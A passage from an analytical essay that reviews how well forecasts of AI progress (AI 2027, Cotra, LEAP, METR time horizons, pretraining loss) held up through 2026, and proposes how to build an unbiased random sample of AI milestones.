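Cotra, who came third in the survey, made similar errors. In a review on Planned Obsolescence, Cotra reports overestimating progress on nearly every benchmark except FrontierMath and underestimating revenue, with a forecast of about $17 billion. This reverses the usual story, in which people underestimate test scores and overestimate usefulness. Three members of the AI Futures Project's staff came 10th, 16th and 41st out of 413. The project named only staff who agreed to be named, so the staff as a whole may have done worse than these ranks suggest.

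### How the writers of AI 2027 graded it

The AI 2027 scenario gives dated figures for many quantities, from computing power to company valuations, so its writers can check how quickly reality is moving along the same path. In effect they calculate

pace = time the scenario took to reach a value / time reality took

If the scenario has a figure doubling in six months and it actually takes nine, the pace is 67%. The writers then use the average pace to adjust their dates for everything still to come.

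In February 2026 Lifland and Kokotajlo averaged the pace within each category of prediction and then across categories, which gave between 58% and 66%. A simple average of the 15 individual predictions gave 75%, and their median was 84%. Seven of the 15 concerned computing power, which was mostly growing on schedule. Lifland and Kokotajlo didn't want computing power to dominate, because they think it is a weaker indicator of what AI can do. Their reason is sensible, but the widely quoted 65% therefore depends on how they grouped the predictions, much as the Metaculus tournament's average depended on how many questions concerned research papers.

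The individual results varied widely. In the scenario, the top score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the best actual score was 74.5%. OpenAI's revenue was about $20 billion, slightly above the scenario's $18 billion, and its valuation reached $500 billion in October, four months later than in the scenario. Time horizons at 80% success were growing at 66% of the pace on the graph the writers originally shared, but that graph contained an error. Compared with a central path from the underlying model, the pace was 104%.

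The lowest score was for the speedup that AI gives to research on AI software, which was moving at only 17% of the scenario's pace. In the comments on Second Thoughts, a blog that had cited the figure, both writers explained that they had since lowered their estimate of the speedup at the scenario's start. The speedup had grown about as fast as they expected, but from a lower level.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a scenario has the speedup rising from 1.3 to 1.6 in a year, and the writers later decide that it really rose from 1.05 to 1.35. The increase is 0.3 in both cases, but the scenario starts at 1.3, so only the rise from 1.3 to 1.35 counts as progress along its path. That is a sixth of the predicted increase, or 17%. A forecast can therefore score very badly because it had the wrong starting value, even if it was right about the rate of change. Nobody can observe the speedup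 directly, and METR's trial with programmers gave the writers good reason to lower their estimate.

By August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) put the pace at 70% to 90%, depending on the method, in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. They used 75% for their dates, up from 65%. Part of the rise was real, since revenue had moved further ahead of the scenario and valuations had caught up with it. But the writers had also removed some old predictions, including the mid-2025 benchmark scores, one of which was the miss on SWE-bench Verified. Some of the rise may therefore have come from dropping a bad result.

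Their biggest remaining error was again in forecasting public opinion. The three wondered whether they had chosen a poor measure, because AI seemed much more prominent than a year before even though the poll showed no change. A reader commenting on *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* objected that this impression came from selection, since the people they notice are the ones most likely to react to AI news. Another commenter, apparently one of the writers, agreed that people with no other information should trust the poll over the impression.

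### How the speedup affects the dates

Estimates of how much AI speeds up programmers also feed directly into the group's forecasts. One of its milestones is the Automated Coder, an AI so useful that the leading company would rather lose its human software engineers than its AI coding tools. In their simplest model, the part of the speedup above 1 grows exponentially. If *u* is the speedup today, *U* is the speedup at the milestone and *d* is the doubling time, then

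time remaining = *d* × log₂[(*U* − 1) / (*u* − 1)]

In August, Kokotajlo estimated a current speedup of 2, a speedup of 20 at the milestone, and a doubling time of five months. Reaching the milestone would take 4.2 doublings, or about 21 months, which puts it in May 2028.

Estimates of today's speedup varied widely. METR's second trial had suggested 1.04 to 1.2, but the developers who would gain most from AI had often chosen not to take part. Anthropic's employees, surveyed in April, gave an average of 4, but they may well have been too optimistic, as the developers in METR's first trial were. With the other two numbers unchanged, a speedup of 1.2 gives a date of about May 2029, and a speedup of 4 gives about September 2027. The choice between the trial and the survey therefore changes the date by about 20 months.

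The group's dates moved later during 2025, when progress was slower than in the scenario. Then AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder earlier, from late 2029 to mid-2028, and by August it had moved to November 2027. Two revisions in the same direction are too few to show that Kokotajlo was failing to learn from past mistakes.

A much larger surprise came in November, when METR estimated that Anthropic's pace of progress had doubled. Lifland and colleagues calculate that AI's contribution alone was making progress 1.7 times as fast, which is five months ahead of AI 2027. In August, even their most aggressive model had given this less than a 4% chance. Within three months, they had gone from calling their scenario too fast to finding it too slow on one of its most important measures. But METR wouldn't have been surprised by a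 total speedup anywhere from 1.3 to 3, so the five-month figure could easily change.

### A forecast that looked too low by March

Cotra made new forecasts on January 14, 2026. The best model at the time, Claude Opus 4.5, had a time horizon of 4 hours and 49 minutes at 50% success on METR's software tasks. The trend since 2019 implied a little under 20 hours by the end of the year. Because progress might recently have sped up, Cotra chose a median of 24 hours, with a 20% chance of less than 15 hours and a 20% chance of more than about 40.

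In February, METR estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which was half of the forecast with ten months left. On March 5, Cotra said it was no longer plausible that AI would still fail half the time on 24-hour tasks in December, and now expected a horizon of more than 100 hours.

The measurement was very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR had few tasks long enough to test the model properly. On Planned Obsolescence, Cotra therefore relies more on the results for particular tasks. The suite had 19 tasks that would take a person more than eight hours, and Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time, though only four reliably. This is good evidence that the January forecast for December was too low, but Cotra judged it before it resolved, and people are more likely to do that after a surprising result.

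On a broader measure from the same set of forecasts, however, AI was roughly on schedule or slightly behind. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines the results of dozens of benchmarks into a single number. The top score in January was 154, and Cotra forecast 169 for the end of the year. Steady progress towards that forecast would have put the index at about 163 in mid-August, and the AI Futures Project's model used a current value of 161.

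### All ten of Cotra's tasks

In January Cotra also listed ten tasks that AI couldn't yet do. Cotra gave five of them about an 80% chance of becoming possible by the end of 2026, and five harder ones about a 20% chance. That summer, when AI was proving dozens of obscure theorems, Cotra decided that it could already do one of the harder tasks, which was in mathematics. Checking that claim led Cotra to rescore the whole list for Planned Obsolescence (2026), with help from the AI models Fable and Sol.

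| Task | Chance given in January | Status on August 13 |
|---|---|---|
| Play Pokémon as well as a typical ten-year-old | 80% | Done |
| Organize a child's birthday party for about 20 guests | 80% | Unclear |
| Make a coherent four-minute video from one paragraph | 80% | Not yet, but on track |
| Make a simple two-hour visual novel game from one paragraph | 80% | Probably done |
| Solve the hardest problem at the 2026 Mathematical Olympiad | 80% | Done |
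| Play the new game Slay the Spire 2 like a top player | 20% | No |
| Organize a wedding for 100 guests | 20% | No, and far from it |
| Make a ten-minute film fit for a festival | 20% | Not yet, but possible by December |
| Make an excellent text adventure or visual novel | 20% | No |
| Write a paper that a top mathematics or theory journal would accept | 20% | Ambiguous |

The surprise in mathematics that prompted the exercise turned out to be debatable. AI had settled more than a dozen open questions, but several people told Cotra that it couldn't explain its results well enough to write the paper on its own. Cotra thinks AI has beaten the forecast in spirit, because the forecast was mostly about the mathematics.

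Cotra's probabilities imply five successes by the end of the year. By August 13, 60% of the time had passed, so if we spread the chances evenly, we should expect about three. There were three if we count Pokémon, the Olympiad and the visual novel, and five if we also count the birthday party and the paper. With so few tasks, even five would be about one and a half standard deviations above the expected number, so the results are consistent with the forecasts being either right or somewhat too slow.

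Cotra judges that AI was reaching the milestones 30% to 50% faster than forecast. Mathematics was well ahead, the two kinds of game task were a bit ahead, and video and logistics were roughly on track. This order fits the pattern from the METR trial, because a program can check a proof, while the parents themselves have to judge whether the party went well. Cotra also notes that the tasks were chosen partly because they were easy to specify, which makes them easier for AI than most tasks. However, several people Cotra respects had said in January that the forecasts were probably too optimistic.

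Some of the verdicts depend on the grader. Fable thought an AI had probably organized a birthday party somewhere without anyone reporting it, while Sol thought the milestone was still unmet. If Fable is right, the success may have gone unreported because people have little reason to announce a birthday party. An AI-planned wedding would attract more attention, and Cotra is confident she would have heard about one.

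### The same horizon, forecast by other people

The spring 2026 round of LEAP, the panel that had forecast a Millennium Prize solution, included people with a wider range of views. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports their forecasts of the longest time horizon at 80% success that AI would reach by the end of the year. This horizon is much shorter than the one at 50% because the model must succeed more reliably. The longest was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on April 20. The median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public.

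On May 8, three days before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview. That already exceeded the public's forecast for December and was within half an hour of the other two forecasts. The experts' median implied that the horizon would keep doubling about every seven months, roughly the rate from 2019 to 2025, rather than slow down in 2026. Cotra had already suspected in January that this trend was out of date.

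They did expect a slowdown in the longer term. If the horizon at 80% success kept doubling every seven months from 3.4 hours, it would reach eight hours in the autumn of 2027, but the experts' median date was 2030. Superforecasters gave 2028 and the public 2037. The superforecasters therefore expected faster progress than the experts did, the reverse of the pattern on AI in the 2022 tournament.

Claude Mythos Preview's result remains the clearest published check on these forecasts. Horizons on METR's original chart doubled every four months, according to Newsroom America. If that rate also applied at 80% success and held until the end of December, the horizon would then be about 12 hours. METR's November update added much longer and more open-ended tasks, so the year-end figure may not be strictly comparable with the one people had in mind in April.

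The exact value also depends on METR's estimates of how long its tasks take people. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, recalculated the horizons to allow for people who had tried a task and failed. This raised them by 28% to 47%, which would move Claude Mythos Preview from just below the experts' median to above it. A larger systematic error in the human times could change horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. But the doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. Forecasts of the horizon on a given date are therefore much more sensitive to METR's methods than forecasts of how fast it will grow.

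On a path that matches the speed of the AI 2027 scenario, Lifland and Kokotajlo expected a horizon of about three working weeks, or roughly 120 hours, at 80% success by the end of 2026. The LEAP experts expected 3.4 hours. If the horizon does turn out to be 12 hours, it will be more than three times the experts' forecast but only a tenth of the scenario's. Both groups know the field well, so whether that result fits the claim that "AI progress keeps beating forecasts" depends on whose forecasts we use.

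Cotra also erred in different directions in different years, overestimating most benchmarks in 2025 and underestimating the time horizon in 2026. The more likely explanation is that progress on software tasks sped up around the start of 2026, by more than even people who expected some acceleration had allowed for. Overcorrection for the previous year's optimism is less likely, because the median of Cotra's time horizon forecast was already above the long-run trend.

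### Did progress speed up in 2026?

OpenAI's figures on pretraining are the most direct evidence that something changed. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token in a huge amount of text, before any training in how to follow instructions or solve problems. To measure how well it predicts, developers take a text of *N* tokens that the model hasn't seen and calculate

log-perplexity = −(1/*N*) × Σ ln(*p*)

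where *p* is the probability that the model gave to each token that actually came next. This is the pretraining loss, and lower is better.

In November OpenAI published the loss of 13 models going back to GPT-3.5, all measured on the same private sample of its own code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, written for METR by Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), fits two straight lines to the data, with a break in February 2026. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year before the break and about 0.156 a year after it, 7.1 times as fast. At those rates, the loss fell more in nine months of 2026 than in the previous three and a half years.

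This evidence avoids several of the selection effects in forecasts of milestones. OpenAI tested every model on the same text, and nobody chose the questions because earlier models had failed them. But OpenAI chose when to publish the data, and the sample is code, on which AI has improved especially quickly. A straight-line fit to so few models also can't show precisely when the change happened or how long it will last.

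A lower loss doesn't translate directly into a more useful model. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, explains that loss leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that teaches models to write code and solve science problems. Kaplan still considers loss an excellent research tool because it can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining.

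Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that neither of two broader measures, the Epoch Capabilities Index and METR's own index, has so far departed from its trend the way the loss has. METR's researchers suggest that models may differ in how well they use extra output, such as long chains of reasoning, but they present this as a hypothesis in a note that had less review than their usual reports. Because of this mismatch, a forecaster who had predicted the fall in loss perfectly could still have overestimated the next benchmark scores.

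The break may also be a one-time recovery. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, points out that OpenAI had struggled to scale up pretraining for about two years, and that its president described the model it finished around March 2026 as two years of research coming together. If so, the company applied a backlog of improvements all at once, and the steep line can be explained without any help from AI researchers. Lifland and Kokotajlo were very unsure, but they guessed in February that no leading company had done a much larger training run than the one for GPT-4.5 a year earlier, which fits this account.

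A similar argument applies to Anthropic. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (a thread begun in 2024), notes that OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Anthropic's models sped up similarly in late 2025. Each company sped up once, so the best models are not now improving at four times the original rate. On this view, the acceleration that METR found at Anthropic could have come from a late start on reasoning training rather than from coding agents.

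The timing favors nostalgebraist's explanation for the forecasts that failed in the spring. Cotra's and LEAP's forecasts looked too low because of Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview. Both models came from Anthropic, so a change in OpenAI's pretraining can't have caused those misses. That change could matter more for OpenAI's results later in the year. If gw is right, the loss will fall more slowly again once OpenAI has used up its backlog, and forecasts for 2027 that extend the 2026 trend will be too high.

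## What the cases share, and what an unbiased sample would require

Forecasters underestimated AI's time horizon in 2026, but a year earlier economists and machine learning experts had greatly overestimated how much time AI would save programmers. The table compares all seven cases. "Too little" means forecasters expected less progress than occurred, and "too much" means they expected more.

| Case | Who chose the questions, and when | Type of task | Who forecast | Progress they expected | Selection effects that remain |
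|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, MMLU and the Olympiad | Organizers of two contests, 2021 and 2022 | Mostly benchmarks | Paid online forecasters, superforecasters, experts | Too little on mathematics and language, slightly too much on robustness | Few separate tests; Olympiad gold counted only because it came early |
| 2016 survey | Survey team, after interviewing researchers | 32 varied tasks | AI researchers | About right in total; too little on text and code, too much on games and robotics | Untried tasks count as failures |
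| Metaculus tournament | Organizers, by 2020 | Benchmarks, computing power, papers, economy | Contestants on a forecasting site | Too little on benchmarks, too much on computing power and papers | Arbitrary mix of questions; several questions about the same test |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Test makers, by April 2025 | Short academic questions | The test makers | Slightly too much, if anything | Models' failures decided which questions stayed |
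| Open mathematics problems | AI users, often after success; a forecasting panel, 2025 | Proofs | Experts, superforecasters, the public | Too little on the Millennium problems | Unannounced failures; extra effort on famous problems |
| Trial with programmers | Researchers and developers, 2025 | Everyday programming | Economists, AI experts, the developers | Too much | A single question; developers held back tasks |
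| Forecasts for 2025 and 2026 | Survey organizers and individual forecasters, 2024 to 2026 | Benchmarks, software, revenue, opinion | Mostly people expecting fast progress | Mixed in 2025, often too little in 2026 | Some forecasts judged early, after a surprise |

Forecasters expected too little progress in some part of five cases and too much in some part of six.

### What the direction of the error depends on

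Seven cases can't separate the effects of task, forecaster, year and selection method, because all four changed together. Comparisons within a case are more useful, since the same people forecast different things at about the same time.

These comparisons suggest that forecast errors depend most on the type of task. The researchers surveyed in 2016 underestimated progress in text generation and overestimated it in robotics. The Metaculus contestants underestimated progress on benchmarks but overestimated computing power. In Cotra's list for 2026, mathematics was well ahead of the forecast, while video and logistics were roughly on schedule. The Metaculus contestants and Cotra both underestimated progress most on tasks that a program can check.

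The 2016 survey doesn't fit that pattern, since a program can score most games but can't easily judge a piece of writing. Forecasters also expected too much progress on adversarial robustness and SWE-bench Verified, both of which a program can score. Lack of effort may explain the slow progress on games, but not on SWE-bench Verified, which companies trained hard for. Forecasters underestimated AI companies' revenue too, and revenue isn't a task. Epoch AI suggests that its respondents did worse on revenue and public opinion partly because they had less good data to extrapolate. That could explain why those errors were large, but not why they went in opposite directions.

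The choice of forecaster seems to affect the size of the error more than its direction. When several groups answered the same question, they usually erred in the same direction. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters and experts both underestimated language models and overestimated green hydrogen. The economists, AI experts and developers in the programming trial were all too optimistic. Across all the tournament's resolved questions, the Forecasting Research Institute found that the most and least accurate groups of participants differed by only 0.18 standard deviations. A separate sample of the educated public did far worse, scoring about as well as a participant at the 3rd percentile. People with extreme views are an exception to the shared direction of error, since the AI 2027 scenario's pace was too fast in 2025 while many other forecasts were too slow.

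The year a forecast was made also matters, but its effect is hard to separate from the task's. Many of the clearest underestimates date from 2021 to 2022 and from 2026, when language models and then AI agents improved suddenly. Forecasts made just before a jump will look too cautious, but those made just after it may not. If progress comes in jumps, a review of one or two years could find a large bias that a review of ten years would not.

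The balance of errors also varies with how the cases were selected. In the 2016 survey and the Metaculus tournament, organizers fixed a long list in advance, graders later counted the failures, and the errors roughly cancelled. The most one-sided records consist of a few famous results. We would expect this if selection produced part of the pattern. It can't have produced all of it, because the panel asked about the Millennium problems before AI solved any of them.

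### Drawing the sample

To find out how often AI beats forecasts, we would first need to define the population of milestones, the full set that the answer should describe. It could be every task in the US government's O*NET database of what workers do, or every AI benchmark published in a given year, including those that nobody mentioned again. Whoever runs the study must choose the population before seeing any results, or they could pick one that gives the answer they like.

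The next step is to divide the population of milestones into types, such as mathematics, programming, office work and physical work, and sample at random within each type. A random sample from the whole list might include very few physical tasks by chance. Sampling within types guarantees enough of each, and analysts can then weight the results to restore the original proportions.

Each task then needs a date and a grading rule. For a task from the occupational list, the rule might be that by December 31, 2029, an AI system does the work at least as well as a typical worker. Three people who do that work for a living could judge the results without knowing whether a person or an AI produced them. Open Philanthropy notes that human judges can make almost any vague forecast precise, but often at a prohibitive cost. Paying for judges would keep the list from shrinking to tasks that a program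 can grade.

The graders should not work for AI companies. Sarma and colleagues recommend that forecasting institutions be independent of the organizations whose futures they predict, and that access to test questions be strictly controlled. If a company knew which tasks were on the list, it could train for them, and they would no longer represent the tasks left out.

Several groups should forecast every milestone during the same few weeks. Levermore proposed comparing technical experts, professional forecasters and political pundits. Forecasters shouldn't be able to skip questions, because they would probably skip the ones they found hardest. They should also all start with the same up-to-date information. One of Steinhardt's contestants suspected that showing the current score on the forecasting site lowered uninformed people's answers, and an outdated revenue figure seems to have lowered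 answers in the 2025 survey. The organizers should also record two simple predictions for comparison, one that assumes no change and one that extends the trend.

On the scoring day, graders check every milestone, including those AI has not reached, and compare the number reached with the sum of the forecast probabilities. Dillon's *An examination of Metaculus resolved AI predictions* did this for 41 date questions, avoiding the selection effect that made Olympiad gold look early.

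Counting tasks nobody has tried as failures makes AI progress look slower than it is. Leaving them out makes it look faster, because people mostly try tasks they expect AI to manage. The fairest solution is to test AI on a random sample of the untried tasks. Suppose 60 of 200 tasks are untried on the scoring day, and testers try 20 of them. If AI completes five, the best estimate is that it could do about 15 of the 60. The study should report this estimate separately from the number of tasks AI had already done.

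### Unbiased relative to what?

Even a perfect random sample is unbiased only for the population it was drawn from. The table below gives an invented example with three types of task. The second column shows the share of milestones that arrived earlier than forecast, and the remaining columns show the weight of each type in three possible populations.

| Type of task | Early arrivals | Weight by number of milestones | Weight by economic value | Weight by relevance to AI research |
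|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software and mathematics | 80% | 50% | 20% | 70% |
| Other desk work | 50% | 20% | 50% | 25% |
| Physical work | 30% | 30% | 30% | 5% |
| **Weighted share of early arrivals** | | **59%** | **50%** | **70%** |

All three calculations use the same results for each type, and none contains a mistake. Someone who counts milestones would find that AI usually beats forecasts, someone who weights by economic value would find no bias, and someone interested in AI research would find a large bias.

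The same thing happens with real data. The average position in the Metaculus tournament was 0.44 when every question counted equally. An average of 0.5 would mean no bias. If the tournament's four categories counted equally instead, the average would be 0.37, a stronger sign that forecasters expected too much.

The best weights depend on the purpose. A government planning for unemployment should weight by economic value. Someone forecasting AGI may have good reason to weight by relevance to AI research, since progress there could speed up everything else. Epoch AI explains that about half of the 2025 survey concerned benchmarks related to AI research, because the survey was meant to track the view that automating such research would cause a surge in capabilities. That design is reasonable, but the survey's results shouldn't be taken to represent AI progress in general.

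### How many questions are enough?

Related questions carry less information than unrelated ones, because a single new model can settle several at once. If *n* questions have an average correlation of *r*, they are worth

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

independent questions. Four questions with a correlation of 0.5 are worth 4 / 2.5, or 1.6. Adding more of the same kind hardly helps, because the total can never exceed 1/*r*. With a correlation of 0.5, a thousand questions are worth just under two.

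We also need to know how many independent questions would reveal a bias. Suppose each result is equally likely to fall on either side of the median forecast if there is no bias, and we want to detect a true share *p* of early arrivals. The usual standards are a 5% chance of reporting a bias when there is none (5% significance) and an 80% chance of detecting a real one (80% power). The number of questions required is then

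*n* = [(1.96 × 0.5 + 0.84 × √(*p*(1 − *p*))) / (*p* − 0.5)]²

For a share of 60%, this gives about 194 questions. A larger bias takes far fewer questions to detect, about 47 for a share of 70% and about 20 for 80%. A share of 55% takes about 780.

The seven cases contain roughly 125 questions with known answers, too few to reliably detect a 60% share even if all the questions were independent. *Exploring Metaculus's AI track record* covers 64 yes-or-no questions and 88 numerical ones, which is still too few. If questions came in groups of four, with a correlation of 0.5 within each group and none between groups, a study would need about 485 of them to match 194 independent ones. Getting a separate answer for each type of task would require that many questions per type.

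Correlation across the whole field is a more serious problem. If every AI milestone had a correlation of just 0.01 with every other, no number of questions from one period could give more information than 100 independent ones. A breakthrough would bring many milestones forward together, and only repeating the study in different years would help us tell whether the forecasters were habitually too cautious or had been unlucky once.

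This limit doesn't apply if we only want to know what happened to a particular list in a particular period. A random sample of 194 milestones from a long list lets us estimate the share that arrived early to within about seven percentage points, no matter how correlated the outcomes are. So one round of sampling could correct a misleading collection of stories about the past few years, but it would be much less useful for deciding how far to adjust the next forecast.

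### Earlier samples of technology forecasts

Mullins (2018) tried something similar with old technology forecasts in *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts*. The study used 769 forecasts with horizons of at least ten years, taken from 16 documents published between 1964 and 2000. Open Philanthropy had chosen the documents for their rigor and relevance, so they weren't a random sample, but Mullins's team extracted as many forecasts as possible from each instead of picking memorable ones.

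The team could verify 435 of the forecasts. A forecast counted as a success if its predicted date was off by no more than 30% of the forecast period, so a ten-year forecast could be up to three years early or late. By this standard, 152 (35%) succeeded, including 47 of 128 technology forecasts and 17 of 91 economic forecasts. Mullins estimated that random guesses would succeed 21% of the time, but Open Philanthropy doesn't find that comparison convincing.

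Mullins concludes that long-term forecasts are as likely to be too early as too late. But this finding is based only on the 236 forecasts in the statistical analysis whose events had a known date. Another 187 forecasts had no known event date, presumably in most cases because the event hadn't happened. If most of those were overdue, the forecasters expected too much change.

The effect is clearest in the expert forecasts, nearly all of which came from a single 1964 study. Of the 58 in the analysis, 19 had a date for the event, and those events came an average of six years earlier than forecast. The other 39 had no such date. A reader who saw only the 19 would think the experts had badly underestimated the pace of technology.

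Some of the early arrivals may also reflect how graders read the forecasts. The 1964 experts predicted a "lightweight, rocket-type personnel armament" for 1984, although the bazooka dates from 1942. Mullins's graders suspected that they were misinterpreting such forecasts. Another prediction in the 1964 study was that automation would have advanced by 2000 to "sophisticated, high-IQ machines", which could be true or false depending on what counts as a high IQ. Open Philanthropy uses this example to show why we can learn so little from old forecasts. It also notes that forecasters rarely stated probabilities, so we often can't tell whether a low success rate shows overconfidence.

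In an earlier project that covered only technology, *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (2013), Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues also found that errors in both directions were equally common. Forecasts about computers and robots were more accurate than those about other technologies, though the reason wasn't clear from the data. The team later extended the work to 300 documents. According to New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026), the team extracted 2,279 forecasts and verified fewer than half of them (1,055).

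Other reviews found large differences between fields. Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, reviewed a set of forecasts from 1967 and judged about 80% of those in computing and communication correct, but less than about 50% in every other field. *Learning from Past Forecasts and Assessments* describes a 1976 review by George Wise, in which the share of correct forecasts ranged from 18% for housing technology to 78% in the best of 18 areas. The overall success rate therefore depends heavily on how many forecasts come from each field.

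The 1967 forecasts listed 100 innovations that the forecasters considered very likely by 2000. Open Philanthropy thinks they probably expected 90% to 95% of these to arrive. If so, they were overconfident even about computing. But such a list can hardly show that experts were too cautious, because it leaves out whatever they thought impossible or never imagined. A sample of AI milestones therefore needs tasks that look out of reach as well as tasks that look close.

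### Questions written by machines

Writing hundreds of good questions by hand is slow, but AI can now do much of the work. In *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) had AI agents read 2,500 texts, mostly news articles, and draft 14,073 questions. Other agents removed duplicates and any question that seemed trivial, ambiguous or hard to resolve, which left 1,499. AI agents also determined the answers a few months later.

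The questions were of good quality. A person checked 100 of them and found three that should have been cancelled, and Bosse and colleagues estimate a cancellation rate of about 4%, compared with about 8% on Metaculus. They also estimate that about 5% of the automatic answers were wrong. Random errors at that rate would make a true 60% share of early arrivals look like 59%, and detecting the bias would take about 240 questions instead of 194, which is a small increase if questions take almost no effort to produce.

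The subjects of the questions are a bigger problem. The largest groups of questions concerned regulation, American politics and the economy, and Bosse and colleagues acknowledge that starting from the news favors current affairs over science and technology. News articles would also bring back the effect of publicity, since journalists write about the AI systems that companies announce. The starting text largely determines what the questions are about, so organizers could give the agents tasks drawn at random from an occupational list instead of news articles.

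The filter would still favor tasks that are easy to check. A question was kept only if an AI agent rated it very certain that another agent could find the answer online. That would exclude most questions about whether AI can run a shop or comfort a patient, even if they were on the original list. The questions also resolved within about three months, whereas an AI milestone may take years. A human checker needed 13 minutes per question, or about 42 hours for 194 of them, but METR's single question about programmers took hundreds of hours of work to answer. Machines can reduce the work of asking questions and looking up answers, but someone must still run the experiments that some questions depend on.

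The forecasting itself is easier to organize. *A Dynamic Benchmark of AI Forecasting Capabilities* (2024) drew 1,000 questions at random from a larger bank and put them to AI models, the public and superforecasters. It tested how well AI forecasts events, but the same procedure would work for forecasts about AI. Bosse and colleagues warn that question sets built from regularly published data, such as economic indicators, tend to be trivial or highly correlated, so a bank of AI questions shouldn't just ask about the same few benchmarks at different dates.

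### What such a sample would probably show

The existing lists allow a rough guess at how often AI progress beats forecasts. They include 31 numerical questions with fixed dates whose results we can place above or below the median forecast. These come from Steinhardt's contest and his own forecasts a year later, the three benchmarks in the 2022 tournament, the later question about QuALITY, the five benchmarks in the 2025 survey, and Dillon's 16 numerical questions. Progress was faster than forecast on 19 of the 31, or 61%. If the questions were independent and the forecasts unbiased, chance would produce a split at least this uneven more than a quarter of the time. Six of the questions are about MATH or MMLU, and without them the count falls to 14 of 25, or 56%. Progress also tended to be faster than forecast on the benchmark questions in the Metaculus tournament.

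On the yes-or-no questions, by contrast, slightly fewer events happened than the forecasts implied. By Levermore's count AI had done ten of the 2016 survey's tasks by 2023, 11 of Dillon's developments happened, and OpenAI raised all three of its remaining danger ratings. The total is 24, against about 28 forecast. The gap is only a little over one standard deviation, so luck could easily explain it too.

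In a random sample of varied AI milestones, forecast and scored before 2026, probably between 45% and 65% would therefore have arrived early. This range is a judgment, because nobody drew the existing questions at random and many of them overlap. It is fairly certain that the share would have been well below 100%, despite the impression the best-known stories might give, but much less certain that it would have been above 50%.

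For software and mathematics in 2026, the share would probably be well above 60%, given the Millennium problems and the jump in time horizons. The share is much harder to guess for tasks such as organizing a wedding or folding laundry, because few lists include them and hardly anyone has tested them systematically. A new sample would therefore be most informative about that kind of work.
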